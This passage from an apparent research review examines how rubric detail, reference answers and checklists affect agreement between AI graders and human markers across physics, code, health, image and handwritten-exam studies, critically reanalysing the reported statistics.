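The added phrasings helped on one problem, made no difference on another and did harm on the third. The older GPT-3.5 showed a similar gain on the water slides problem, from 40% to 55%, and none on the other two. Some of the harm on the boulder problem is due to chance, because the run with the simple rubric was unusually good. Five more runs with that rubric averaged 65.4%, still well above the 57.8% with the added phrasings.

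Chen and Wan suspect that listing some forms made the model less likely to accept equivalent ones. They found examples of this in the spring problem. The spring's elastic energy is zero by the end, so some students left it out, and GPT-4o marked them down for the missing term. Other students wrote that they had added the change in the spring's length to the height, but the model checked for a formula containing both L and L₀.

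The rewritten rubric allowed for these cases. With a prompt that told the model to compare the explanation with each item explicitly, it raised agreement with human graders from 68.1% to 80.1%. GPT-4o differed from both humans on 8 answers, down from 18. The gain would probably be smaller in a new class, because Chen and Wan tested the new wording on the same answers that had prompted it.

Besides adding phrasings, the rewriting loosened the third item, which had required a particular kind of expression and now requires only a sign that the student adjusted the height. The human graders' scores stayed the same, so the improvement suggests that they had been applying this looser standard from the start. Written instructions often leave out such allowances because people make them without being told.

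On the boulder problem, adding further notes to the detailed rubric raised the match only from 61.7% to 63.6%. A new version, made of the simple items and four short notes about GPT-4o's earlier mistakes, reached 69.5%, but so did the simple rubric without notes when the model had the same instruction to compare. Chen and Wan conclude that notes aimed at a model's actual errors help most. The spring problem supports this, but on the boulder problem the main benefit came from removing the instructors' original notes.

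### Marking schemes for program code

A list of accepted forms is harder to write when students can solve a problem in different ways. To check whether two words are anagrams, for example, a student's program can count the letters in each word, or sort the letters of both words and compare the results. Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, used rubrics with a separate marking scheme for each approach. The scheme for counting letters gives one mark for each of four steps, while the scheme for sorting gives two marks for sorting the letters and two for comparing the sorted words.

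The team compared question-specific rubrics with a general one that scored each piece of code from 0 to 4. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, voted on the scores. One dataset has 80 answers to a university Java exam where students filled in seven missing parts of a program. The other has 150 solutions to 25 practice problems on algorithms. In the table, kappa is chance-corrected agreement on scores sorted into five groups, and the offset is a share of full marks.

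| Dataset | Rubric | Pearson | Kappa | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java exam | General | 0.904 | 0.512 | −0.071 |
| | Question-specific | 0.900 | 0.545 | −0.067 |
| Algorithm problems | General | 0.562 | 0.156 | −0.098 |
| | Question-specific | 0.825 | 0.646 | +0.005 |

The specific rubric made almost no difference on the exam and a very large one on the algorithm problems. However, the grading method for the algorithm problems changed along with the rubric. GPT-4o first decided which of the listed approaches each student had taken, and the graders then applied the marking scheme for that approach. Sorting solutions this way needs a rubric that lists approaches, so it was presumably not done with the general rubric. Some of the gain from 0.562 to 0.825 may therefore come from the sorting.

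The human scores also favour the specific rubric. Two final-year students had marked the solutions with the same step-by-step schemes that the models later received. A model with the general scale could interpret the code perfectly and still lack the information that sorting the letters is worth half the marks. The comparison is therefore fair for a teacher who wants a model to follow an existing marking scheme, but biased as a test of whether detail improves a model's judgement of code.

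Pathak and colleagues attribute the tie on the exam to the reference solution that the prompt included with both rubrics. The exam gave students a template to complete, so their code tended to resemble the reference solution, and comparing the two was enough to find most mistakes. Solutions to the algorithm problems varied more, and a single reference solution is little help in grading a program that uses a different approach.

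On the exam, the team also tested the specific rubric without voting. When a model applied the whole rubric in one call, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.912. When it judged each step in a separate call, the correlation fell to 0.742, and its scores were on average 11.5 marks out of 35 too low. Separate calls worked better for yes/no questions about chatbot answers, but in both cases the model was more generous when it saw all the criteria together. Huynh and colleagues found that this generosity moved GPT-4o's scores away from those of its human experts, while the graders of the Java exam were fairly lenient themselves.

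### How much the official answer does on its own

If a model solution can make a detailed rubric unnecessary, some of the benefit that studies attribute to detailed rubrics may come from the answers they contain. Suppose a geography rubric gives two marks for "names limestone and explains that rainwater dissolves it" and one mark for "names limestone only". These level descriptors also give away the answer. Comparing this rubric with a bare scale therefore cannot show whether the grading model needed the descriptions of the two levels or only the answer.

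Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tried to separate the two. The main experiment used 24 open questions from Taiwanese national exams and eight sets of answers. Models wrote six of the sets, one contained the official answers, and one was blank. The six judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded every answer three times with the full rubric, producing 3,456 grades in total. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%.

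For 12 of the questions, Lin then collected 1,152 more grades with parts of the rubric removed. The table shows the absolute-agreement ICC between the six judges. The last column shows how far apart the judges placed the six model-written answers, compared with the full rubric. Each value is the median over the five questions on which those answers clearly differed.

| The judges saw | ICC between judges | Change in average score (share of full marks) | Spread between answers |
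|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and the descriptions of each level changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and much less consistent. Part of the fall in the ICC comes from the narrower spread between answers.

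The effect of removing the official answer depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. A mathematics question and one of the civics questions kept their full spread, while questions that a judge could check only against the official answer kept about a third of theirs. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without the official answer, Luna's scores differed from those the judges had given with the full rubric by an average of 0.143 of full marks at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. A reference answer seems to save the model from solving the problem itself, so it should matter less for questions that the model can solve.

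Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of a rubric's effect. The experiment does not quite show this, because no judge saw the criteria without the official answer. If the criteria for these questions contain the answer, as in the limestone example, they might have kept the ICC near 0.88 on their own. Yamauchi and colleagues did test criteria without a reference answer, on other questions, and found that the described criteria alone brought GPT-4o closer to human scores than the reference answer alone.

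The result is also weak evidence about writing tasks. Three of the 12 questions were essays or similar tasks for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with only the question. The scores for the six essays on each of these questions were nearly identical under all conditions. Either the models wrote equally good essays or the judges could not tell them apart, and the data can't show which.

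Agreement between model judges, as measured by ICC, is also weaker evidence than agreement with people, and no human marked these answers. If an official answer contained a misprint, all six judges would probably mark to it, and their ICC would stay high even though every examiner would disagree with them. Lin used the two constructed sets to check for gross errors. The official answers earned 99% of full marks on average, and the blank sheet always earned zero. The judges could therefore recognize perfect and empty answers, but they might not divide the marks for a half-right answer as an examiner would. Descriptions of partial credit should be most useful for that decision.

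Chen and Wan left the reference answer out of their physics prompts because at least two earlier studies had found that including one could make grading worse, especially on complicated problems with several steps. Like a list of accepted phrasings, a reference answer may lead a model to reject a correct answer that takes another form.

### Criteria on top of the official answer

Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison two years earlier in *Grade Like a Human*, with human scores to check against. They collected 40 students' answers to each of six questions from a university operating systems course. Three teaching assistants scored every answer. An OpenAI model then graded the answers using either the standard answer alone or the standard answer and the assistants' grading criteria.

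The criteria raised the correlation with the human scores on five of the six questions, and the average rose from 0.42 to 0.50. The first question improved most. Its correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.74, and its mean absolute error fell from 7.0 to 4.5 points. On another question the correlation rose only from 0.10 to 0.15, so the model could hardly grade it with either rubric. With 40 answers per question, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

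The team found the opposite on six questions from the Mohler dataset, an older public collection of short answers in computer science. Adding criteria to the standard answer lowered the correlation on five of the six, and the average fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Most of that drop comes from one question, on which the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.03. Without that question, the average fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

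Xie and colleagues suggest that the Mohler questions are simple enough for a model to judge without criteria, so adding criteria only restricts it. But the two datasets also differ in who wrote the criteria. In the operating systems course, the human graders wrote the criteria and followed them when scoring. The Mohler dataset has no criteria, so a model wrote some from a sample of scored answers. The human graders never saw these criteria, so a model that follows them closely may depart from the human scores for that reason alone.

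Criteria written by a model are not always worse. In the operating systems course, the same program revised the teaching assistants' criteria and raised the average correlation further, from 0.50 to 0.61. There it started from a marking scheme that the human graders had used. It also learned from scored answers by the same 40 students, which probably inflates the result.

### A Linux exam graded with and without a rubric

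A more recent study used stronger models and far more human-scored answers. For *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 answers from an exam in which second-year students wrote short commands for tasks such as copying files or changing permissions. Three instructors independently graded every answer, and their grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.949.

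The instructors had developed their rubric over several terms. For each question, it lists accepted solutions, frequent errors and the points to deduct for each error. Four models graded the answers with and without it. The instructors gave an average final grade of 5.41 out of 10.

| Model | Pearson, no rubric | Pearson, rubric | Average grade, no rubric | Average grade, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
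| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 4.98 | 5.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.811 | 0.867 | 4.73 | 5.05 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.787 | 0.850 | 4.84 | 5.40 |
| GLM 5 | 0.795 | 0.845 | 4.61 | 5.00 |

All four models had graded too strictly, and the rubric removed between half and nearly all of that offset. It also raised every correlation by 0.05 to 0.06. In Kucia and colleagues' essay experiments, level descriptors changed how harshly Llama 3.1 70B scored but hardly affected its ranking of the essays, whereas here the rubric improved both. A general sense of quality may be enough to rank essays, but it doesn't determine whether a missing option in a command should lose a quarter of the marks or all of them.

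Averaged over the four models, the gain in consistency ICC with the instructors' scores was 0.10 on questions about basic changes to files but only 0.02 on the most advanced questions, where GPT 5.2 and GLM 5 gained almost nothing.

Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rubric matters more than the choice of model, but they compared grading with and without a rubric and did not test rubrics of different quality. Adding the rubric raised each model's ICC by 0.05 to 0.07. The best and worst models differed by 0.05 without the rubric and 0.04 with it, so adding a rubric and changing the model had effects of similar size.

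It is also unclear whether the version without a rubric included the correct answer. According to the description of the method, the correct answer was introduced along with the rubric, but the printed prompt without a rubric already contains it. If the description is right, the gain combines the effects of the answer and the rubric. If the printed prompt is right, the criteria and deductions improved agreement beyond what the correct answer provides. The prompt with the rubric also included an extra instruction to compare the student's answer with the correct solution.

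The second reading would fit the result from the operating systems course, and it does not necessarily contradict Lin. With an official answer, a grader knows what is right, which may be enough for several models to agree. The deductions for common errors show how much credit the instructors thought a partly right answer deserved. Only a comparison with the instructors' own scores can show the value of those deductions, and the Taiwanese experiment did not include one.

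### Criteria for health advice

Health questions often have no single official answer, but a physician can name what a good reply must contain. For HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for good content and negative points for faults. One conversation begins with a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The criteria include ten points for telling her that staff will arrange an urgent transfer if complications arise, and minus ten for advising someone to pull hard on the baby's head.

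Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, used HealthBench to compare four levels of detail:

- No rubric: the judge gives one overall score.
- Five broad axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context, and following instructions.
- Shared clusters: 37 more specific criteria, each of which applies to many conversations.
- Query-specific criteria: those that physicians wrote for the one conversation.

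Open Qwen models of several sizes scored two replies to each question, one by a physician and one meant to be bad. When given a rubric, they checked each criterion in a separate call and added up the points. The measure was how often the physician's reply scored higher.

Query-specific criteria did best with every judge, and the shared clusters also beat having no rubric. The judges often marked both replies as satisfying the broader criteria, which produced many ties. Totals from five yes/no answers are also more likely to tie than totals from a longer list with different weights, so the number of criteria may matter as well as their content.

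Dhole and Agichtein's method of producing bad replies also favours specific criteria, because a model wrote each reply to satisfy the criteria for other, randomly chosen questions. Such a reply may be accurate and polite but fail to address the question, and only a rubric that names the right content is sure to catch this. A general rubric might do better at catching replies that address the right question but give bad advice.

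The experiment also does not measure agreement with human scores. No human scored the replies, and the physician's reply counted as better by definition. Yet when another Qwen model applied the physicians' criteria to replies written by physicians, those replies earned only about 37% of the available positive points on average. A judge could prefer the physician's reply every time and still score both replies very differently from how a physician would.

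### When a model writes the specific rubric

Writing criteria for every question takes experts a lot of time, so Dhole and Agichtein also had a model, Qwen3 14B, write them. The same judge then scored the physicians' replies once with the generated criteria and once with the physicians' own. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when Qwen3 14B was given no examples, 0.47 when it was given random examples of physicians' rubrics, and up to 0.55 when it was given rubrics from the 20 most similar questions. Even with the best generated criteria, the rankings therefore differed quite a lot from those based on the physicians' criteria.

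Without examples, the average score was also slightly below zero, at −0.035 instead of 0.366. The reason may be that some generated criteria subtract points for good behaviour. In the rubric generated for the woman in labour, five of the ten criteria do this, such as minus four for not playing down the urgency of complications. The physicians worded their negative criteria as faults, so that a reply loses points when the description fits it. In the generated rubric, the positive points add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so a reply that did everything right would score zero if the judge applied the criteria as written.

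Anyone who tests a new rubric on one ideal answer before using it would notice such a mistake. Lin's official answers served the same purpose, since low marks for them would have revealed a fault in the rubric or the judge.

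## Experiments with models that grade images

A vision-language model (VLM) that grades a photograph or drawing must first work out what the image contains, whereas a model that grades typed text receives the student's exact words. If a pupil correctly marks 26 on a number line but the VLM reads it as 36, it will reject the answer however good the rubric is. If the VLM reads 26 correctly but withholds credit because the line has no arrowheads, it has misapplied the rubric, and clearer wording might prevent the mistake.

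These two kinds of error can also interact. Added detail may improve reading as well as marking, because a rubric that mentions double bonds prompts the grader to look for them. But if the rubric contains the right answer, a model may read that answer into a blurred photograph.

In 2024, Lee, Kim and colleagues introduced Prometheus-Vision, an early attempt to train a VLM on detailed rubrics. They fine-tuned an open model on about 15,000 rubrics, each with its own criterion and descriptions of the scores from 1 to 5. The model's scores correlated more closely with human scores than those of other open VLMs did. That comparison measures the benefit of the training. To test whether the detail itself helps, researchers would need to have the same model grade the same images with rubrics that differ in detail.

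### Copies of charts, molecules and other images

Periasami, Wang and Dhingra (2026) ran such a comparison in *Vision2Code*. In their benchmark, a model sees an image and writes a program to redraw it, and a VLM then grades the copy against the original. The 539 images come from 15 collections, including charts, geometry problems, molecules, circuits and scanned documents.

The team compared rubrics on 180 pairs of an original image and a copy, 12 from each collection. Four people scored every pair from 0 to 5, and their average score served as the reference. Two VLMs, Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi-K2.6, then graded the pairs with two kinds of rubric. The generic rubric applied four equally weighted criteria to every image: core information, structure and layout, text and annotations, and visual completeness.

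The specific rubrics also had four criteria each, but the team wrote a different set for each collection. For molecules, the criteria were molecular structure (40% of the score), chemical symbols (30%), bond lines and markers (20%) and readability (10%). A program combined the scores and applied caps. For example, a molecule with the wrong structure could score at most 2.5.

The team also tried the specific rubrics without caps, and with caps but equal weights. These are the correlations with the human scores:

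| Rubric | Pearson, Qwen | Pearson, Kimi | Spearman, Qwen | Spearman, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.785 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| Specific, no caps | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.836 |
| Specific, caps and equal weights | 0.835 | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.860 |
| Specific, caps and chosen weights | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.826 | 0.861 |

The full specific rubrics raised Pearson's correlation by 0.05 for Qwen and 0.04 for Kimi, more than switching from Qwen to Kimi did with either rubric. But the generic rubric already worked well. DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that uses no rubric, reached a correlation of only 0.686.

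One reason may be that the generic rubric also described what each score meant. Both prompts used nearly the same descriptions; a 3, for instance, meant a good copy with noticeable problems in structure, text or meaning. The experiment therefore tests whether criteria should fit the type of image, not whether level descriptors help.

The choice of weights hardly mattered, but the caps produced almost 40% of the gain in Pearson's correlation. They take effect after the VLM grades, so this part of the gain comes from how the program combines the criteria, not from better judgements by the model. Without caps, Qwen's rank correlation was 0.794, lower than the 0.817 it reached with the generic rubric. The specific criteria may have separated very bad copies from good ones more clearly but ranked similar copies less accurately. Periasami and colleagues did not try caps with the generic rubric,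 which might have narrowed the gap between the two rubrics.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. With 180 pairs, a correlation of 0.785 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.84, although the difference between two rubrics can be estimated more precisely than this when both are used on the same images. Correlation also doesn't measure whether scores are consistently too high or too low, so it is unclear which rubric brought the average score closer to the human one.

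The team also tested whether the graders detect small faults. It took 71 copies that both VLMs had scored at 4.5 or higher and introduced one error into each program, aimed at one criterion. The score for that criterion fell in 65 cases with Qwen and 68 with Kimi, by an average of 2.36 and 2.02 points. These drops are too large to be chance variation, since regrading an unchanged copy moved its final score by only 0.09 points for Qwen and 0.16 for Kimi.

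Both graders had the most trouble with geometry, where they missed faults such as a shortened side of a trapezoid or a missing right-angle mark. Qwen also overlooked a changed chemical bond, although the molecule rubric has a criterion for bond lines. These look like errors in reading the images, and it isn't obvious that a longer rubric would prevent them. The test used only the specific rubrics, so it doesn't show whether their criteria helped the graders find the other faults.

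### Overall scores and checklists for rendered images

*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write a separate rubric for every task. Each task is to write code that produces a chart, a web page or another graphic. Each rubric is a weighted list of yes/no checks, some on the code and some on the rendered image.

In one example, a model copied a web page but placed the footer over one of the buttons. A grader giving a single overall score awarded the copy 78 out of 100. With the checklist, the copy passed all five checks on the code but only one of five on the image, for an image score of 18%. The first grader's explanation mentions that the footer covers the button, but the grader treated this fault as minor.

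The checklist may have treated the same fault too severely. The misplaced footer caused three of the four failed image checks, which together carry 61% of the weight. Correcting only the footer's position would have raised the image score to 80%. The paper gives no human score for this page, so it is unclear which grader was closer to a person's judgment.

For a broader comparison, twenty people and three VLMs graded 100 charts and web pages, both with one overall score and with the checklists. Each item received two human ratings per method, and nobody rated the same item both ways. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which Yamauchi and colleagues used to check whether a model repeats its own scores:

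α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn at random from all items. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. Like QWK, alpha falls if one grader is consistently stricter than another. The team also reported Kendall's tau, which depends only on the ranking.

| Grader | Alpha, overall score | Alpha, checklist | Tau, overall score | Tau, checklist |
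|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.386 | 0.889 | 0.292 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.861 | 0.282 | 0.643 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.918 | 0.442 | 0.657 |

These gains are among the largest in any study of rubric detail, and tau rose too, so they don't reflect just a change in harshness. However, the human scores changed along with the model scores, because the models' overall scores were compared with people's overall scores, and their checklist scores with people's checklist scores.

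The checklist gave the people and the model the same questions and weights, so agreement was almost certain to increase somewhat. When two people give a page an overall score, one may care about the colours and the other about the layout. If their scores differ widely, no model can agree well with both. The paper does not report how well the people agreed with each other under either method.

An alpha of 0.9 therefore means that a VLM answers the checks much as people do, but not necessarily that its total matches people's overall judgment of the image. In the InfoBench experiment by Huynh and colleagues, for example, the experts' yes/no answers predicted their own overall scores only moderately well. Sun and colleagues could test whether the totals match with their existing data by comparing the models' checklist scores with the overall scores people gave to the same 100 items.

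Two training experiments avoid the problem of the changing reference. In the first, the team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on two equally large sets of examples, one selected by overall scores and the other by checklists. The model trained on the checklist set scored higher on every benchmark, by as much as 24 points on charts written in Vega-Lite. On Design2Code, where the model reproduces a web page from a screenshot, its lead was less than a point. In the second, using checklist scores as training rewards improved a model's chart reproductions by 6.9 points more than using overall scores did. But the checklist method also inspects the code in a separate call, so the added detail may not explain all of these gains.

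For tasks such as copying a web page, the team still gives an overall score a 30% weight in the training reward, because a fixed list of checks can miss a mismatch that is obvious when the two pages are side by side.

### Three-point and five-point scales

In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) kept the separate criteria and changed the number of possible scores. Three AI agents produced 183 chapters of teaching material as narrated videos, animations and slides. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the chapters on a three-point scale and on a five-point scale. Human experts made 275 comparisons, each time saying which of two chapters they preferred.

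The five-point scale halved the number of ties and left the ranking of the agents unchanged. Agreement with the experts' preferences rose from 46.5% to 52.0%, or from 128 comparisons to 143. A tie cannot match an expert's preference for one of the chapters, so the reduction in ties could account for the whole gain. Agreement of 52% is still poor, because a coin toss would match about half of the experts' clear preferences.

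The longer scale also did little to reduce the main disagreement between the VLM and the experts. The experts gave two of the agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, the same win rate of 34.2%. The VLM gave Gemini CLI 49.2% and Codex 33.9% on the three-point scale, and 47.8% and 33.1% on the five-point scale. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the VLM gave too much weight to polish and too little to accurate content. Gemini CLI also ran on the same model that did the grading, which may have favoured its own style.

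LH-Bench also had three models grade the logs of 92 runs in which agents turned designs into websites. When four rubrics written by experts replaced eight written by a model, the average kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.60, but this measures agreement among the three models, not with people. Their agreement with a human expert on single runs was close to zero (a kappa of 0.06), partly because the models graded how the agents had worked, while the expert judged the finished websites. But a VLM that graded screenshots of those websites did hardly better, at 0.08.

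### Reading errors in handwritten work

Handwriting makes reading errors more likely, and several studies have tried to measure these errors. Most used a single rubric throughout, so they show the most that a better rubric could achieve but not the effect of adding detail.

Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, tested three models on photographs of students' work from two university courses. For each of five questions, the instructor had written a rubric of five to nine items, and the model decided which items applied. Whenever a model disagreed with the instructor, the team read its explanation to see whether it had misread the work or misapplied the rubric. The rubrics did not vary. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model:

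| Question | Rubric decisions | Accuracy | Share of errors due to misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error and residual of a solver | 330 | 96% | 92% |
| Steady state of a Markov process | 483 | 99% | 100% |
| Hessian matrix | 1,098 | 99% | 100% |
| Projection of a vector | 1,210 | 89% | 71% |
| Motion of a rigid body | 784 | 93% | 75% |

Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading. That figure seems to be the average of the five percentages in the last column, so the Markov question, with about five errors, counts as much as the projection question, with about 130. If every error counts equally, the share is about 75%. Misreading is still the main cause, but rubric errors are about twice as common as the published figure suggests.

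Many of the misread photographs were blurred or rotated. The main exception to the pattern was GPT-5.1 on the first question, where 76% of its errors came from misapplying the rubric. The rubric already accepted either a vector or its negative, but the model sometimes failed to recognize that a student's answer was the negative.

Some errors don't fit either category. With blurred or rotated photographs, the models sometimes reported text that was not on the page, and this text could resemble the reference solution. The team counted these cases as misreading, but the material supplied for grading may have contributed, since a model without the expected answer would be unlikely to produce text resembling it. Gemini's errors also favoured the student about 2.5 times as often as they hurt the student. An experiment that removed the reference solution from some prompts could show how often it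 affects what the models report.

*Seeing the Big Picture* (Henkel, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) separated reading from grading more directly. In its first experiment, four models graded 288 handwritten answers to arithmetic problems by pupils in Ghana, and also transcribed each pupil's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 89% of the answers correctly but graded 95% correctly. This is possible because mistaking one wrong number for another does not change the grade, and about half of the answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 read 86% correctly but graded only 79% correctly, so it must have misgraded at least some answers that it had read correctly.

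The second experiment used 150 drawings by American elementary pupils, such as number lines and geometric shapes. The models graded each drawing twice, first from the image alone and then with a teacher's description of what it showed, which didn't say whether the drawing was correct. The table shows the models' chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with the teachers' final verdicts.

| Model | Image only | Image and description |
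|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The descriptions at least doubled agreement for three of the models but helped Gemini, which had read the drawings best, only a little. All four models ended up at about the same level. Part of the gain may come from the teachers' judgement rather than from what they saw in the drawings, because the same teachers wrote the descriptions and graded the drawings. The details they mentioned may have hinted at what they considered important.

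The remaining gap must have causes other than the models' ability to see the drawings. Two teachers who graded the drawings independently reached a kappa of only 0.45 before a third settled their disagreements. The rubric's instructions were to accept a drawing that was substantially correct and reject one that was unclear, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Henkel and colleagues deliberately kept the rubric this simple to imitate how schools might use such a system. A more precise rubric, for instance one with a margin of error for points on a number line, might have helped both the teachers and the models, but they didn't try one. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may read drawings better.

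### Adding a rubric to handwritten exam answers

Among the studies of handwriting, only *EduMARS* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared grading with and without a rubric. Its dataset contains 4,501 answers from mock versions of China's college entrance exam, in eight subjects from mathematics to history. Experienced teachers wrote a rubric for each question and gave marks for each step of an answer. In the basic condition, the models received the question, the standard answer and an image of the student's work, but no rubric.

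The team's own method adds a rubric in several steps. The model first lists the key points of the standard answer. It then searches a database of experts' notes on common errors and the marks deducted for them, uses these notes to write a step-by-step marking scheme, and applies it to the student's answer. The team compared this method with three simpler additions to the basic prompt. The table shows Spearman's correlation with the teachers' scores.

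| Added to the basic prompt | Qwen3-VL 235B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.590 | 0.638 | 0.645 |
| Text extracted by a handwriting reader | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.658 |
| Three graded answers | 0.618 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Instructions to grade in stages | 0.635 | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Generated rubric with experts' notes | 0.755 | 0.825 | 0.842 |

The generated rubric helped far more than anything else. It also at least halved the average error, which fell from 19% of full marks to 8% for GPT-5. Grading in stages accounts for some of this improvement, but the rubric and notes together added another 0.12 to 0.15 to the correlation. The experiment cannot separate their effects. The notes describe how teachers penalize particular mistakes, information not available to a model writing a rubric from the standard answer alone.

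A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the rubric better. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B on 11,200 further answers, with and without rubrics. Including the rubrics raised the correlation from 0.545 to 0.615 when the model learned only the final scores, and from 0.560 to 0.635 when it also learned to explain the marks for each step. These gains of about 0.07 are probably closer to the effect of a rubric alone, and are similar to the 0.05 to 0.06 that a rubric added on the typed Linux exam.

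Five teachers, given the same material as the models in the basic condition and no rubric, reached a correlation of 0.945. They presumably knew from experience how examiners divide the marks for such questions. The models needed the rubric and notes to make up for part of that experience, and still ranked the answers less accurately than the teachers.

Extracting the text added only about 0.015 to the correlation, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that reading is not the main obstacle. Levine and colleagues gave their models more help, which can explain why their findings seem to contradict this. Their rubric listed each item to check, so reading was the hardest part left. The models in EduMARS had to work out how many marks to give each step, and they often found the right step and justified it correctly but gave it the wrong number of marks. When a rubric settles how many marks to give, a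 larger share of the remaining errors will come from reading.

The test with extracted text is also a weak measure of reading errors, because the text came from a small recognition model that can misread handwriting too. In the study of pupils' drawings, by contrast, the models received descriptions from people who could see the drawings properly. To estimate the full effect of misreading in EduMARS, the team would have to give the models accurate human transcripts, ideally both with and without a rubric.

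### What an examiner's marks add to a written rubric

Even a rubric with full level descriptors leaves out part of an examiner's standard. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used 485 handwritten answers by undergraduates at four institutions. Examiners had marked each answer on three to five criteria. Every prompt contained the question, a reference answer, one criterion and its level descriptors. The study varied whether the models also learned from marked answers, but it did not vary the rubric.

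With the rubric alone, Qwen2.5-VL reached a QWK of 0.599 on 291 criterion marks held out from training. Fine-tuning on 1,483 of the examiners' marks raised this to 0.727. Two other models improved more, from 0.507 to 0.707 and from 0.483 to 0.659. For Qwen, fine-tuning removed an offset of 0.2 marks and also raised Pearson's correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, so the model learned more from the examples than how harshly to mark.

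Two other lecturers marked the same 291 criteria with the same descriptors and reference answers. The average QWK between pairs of human markers was only 0.551, and the two lecturers gave exactly the same mark in 19.6% of cases. Qwen agreed with the original marks better than the lecturers did, but Tonmoy and colleagues point out that Qwen, unlike the lecturers, had learned from the original examiners' marks. With the rubric alone, Qwen agreed with the original marks about as well as two human markers agreed with each other.

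Unlike fine-tuning, putting one to three marked answers in the prompt lowered QWK for all three models, by 0.01 to 0.05. The examples mainly made InternVL3 mark more harshly. Its average mark went from 0.05 above the examiners' to 0.57 below, while its Pearson correlation barely changed (0.527 to 0.521). The team did not measure how often the models misread the handwriting, so some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from reading these students' handwriting more accurately rather than from applying the examiners' standard better.

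## What marked student work shows about which criteria models score well

The four studies below apply a rubric to real student work and measure agreement for each criterion. Their results suggest where precise wording helps but can't prove it, because the precisely worded criteria are often easier to judge. For example, almost any grader can tell whether a student wrote down the launch speed, however the rubric is worded, but graders may disagree about whether an argument is coherent even with a page of guidance. None of the studies had a model score the same answers with both a vague and a precise version of a criterion, although one on a physics exam comes fairly close.

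### Two rubrics for one physics problem

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o and four instructors grade 20 handwritten answers to one exam problem. In the problem, a student throws a stone from the top of a 40-metre library, and exam-takers calculate when it lands, its speed on landing, and whether it hits a nearby pool.

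The instructors wrote two rubrics, each covering six skills. With the first, a grader looks at the whole solution and scores each skill from 0 to 3, using a description of each level. For mathematical procedures, a 3 means clearly written work without errors. The second is a 20-point checklist that gives credit for particular steps in particular parts of the problem. Tang and colleagues call the first rubric holistic, but it scores each skill separately. The rubrics differ mainly in that the first uses level descriptions that would fit many physics problems, while the second is specific to the question.

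The four instructors and GPT-4o graded ten answers with the first rubric and then ten different answers with the checklist. The ICC among the instructors was 0.88 in the first round and 0.94 in the second. Including GPT-4o, it was 0.89 in the first round and 0.90 to 0.92 in the second, depending on the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's output is. The first-round figures match the published scores only when calculated as ICCs for a single grader, although the paper describes them as the reliability of the graders' average.

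Tang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the rubric matters most for reliability. But the second set of answers may have been easier to grade, since every instructor gave full marks to three of them, compared with one in the first set. The checklist also seems to have helped the instructors more than the model. In the published scores, GPT-4o differed from the instructors' average by 7.8% of full marks with the first rubric and by 7.1% to 9.8% with the checklist.

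The reported gain is largest for middling answers, where the ICC with GPT-4o included rose from 0.30 to between 0.77 and 0.90. But the 0.30 comes from only three answers, and their instructor averages were so close together (11.5 to 14.25 out of 18) that a low ICC was likely anyway.

Adding an example answer with full marks to the prompt eliminated the gain, and the ICC for middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. GPT-4o gave 3 to 6 points out of 20 to an answer the instructors had scored 14.5, and 12.5 to 15.75 points to one they had scored 6.75. Tang and colleagues suspect that a single perfect example made the model less sensitive to partial credit.

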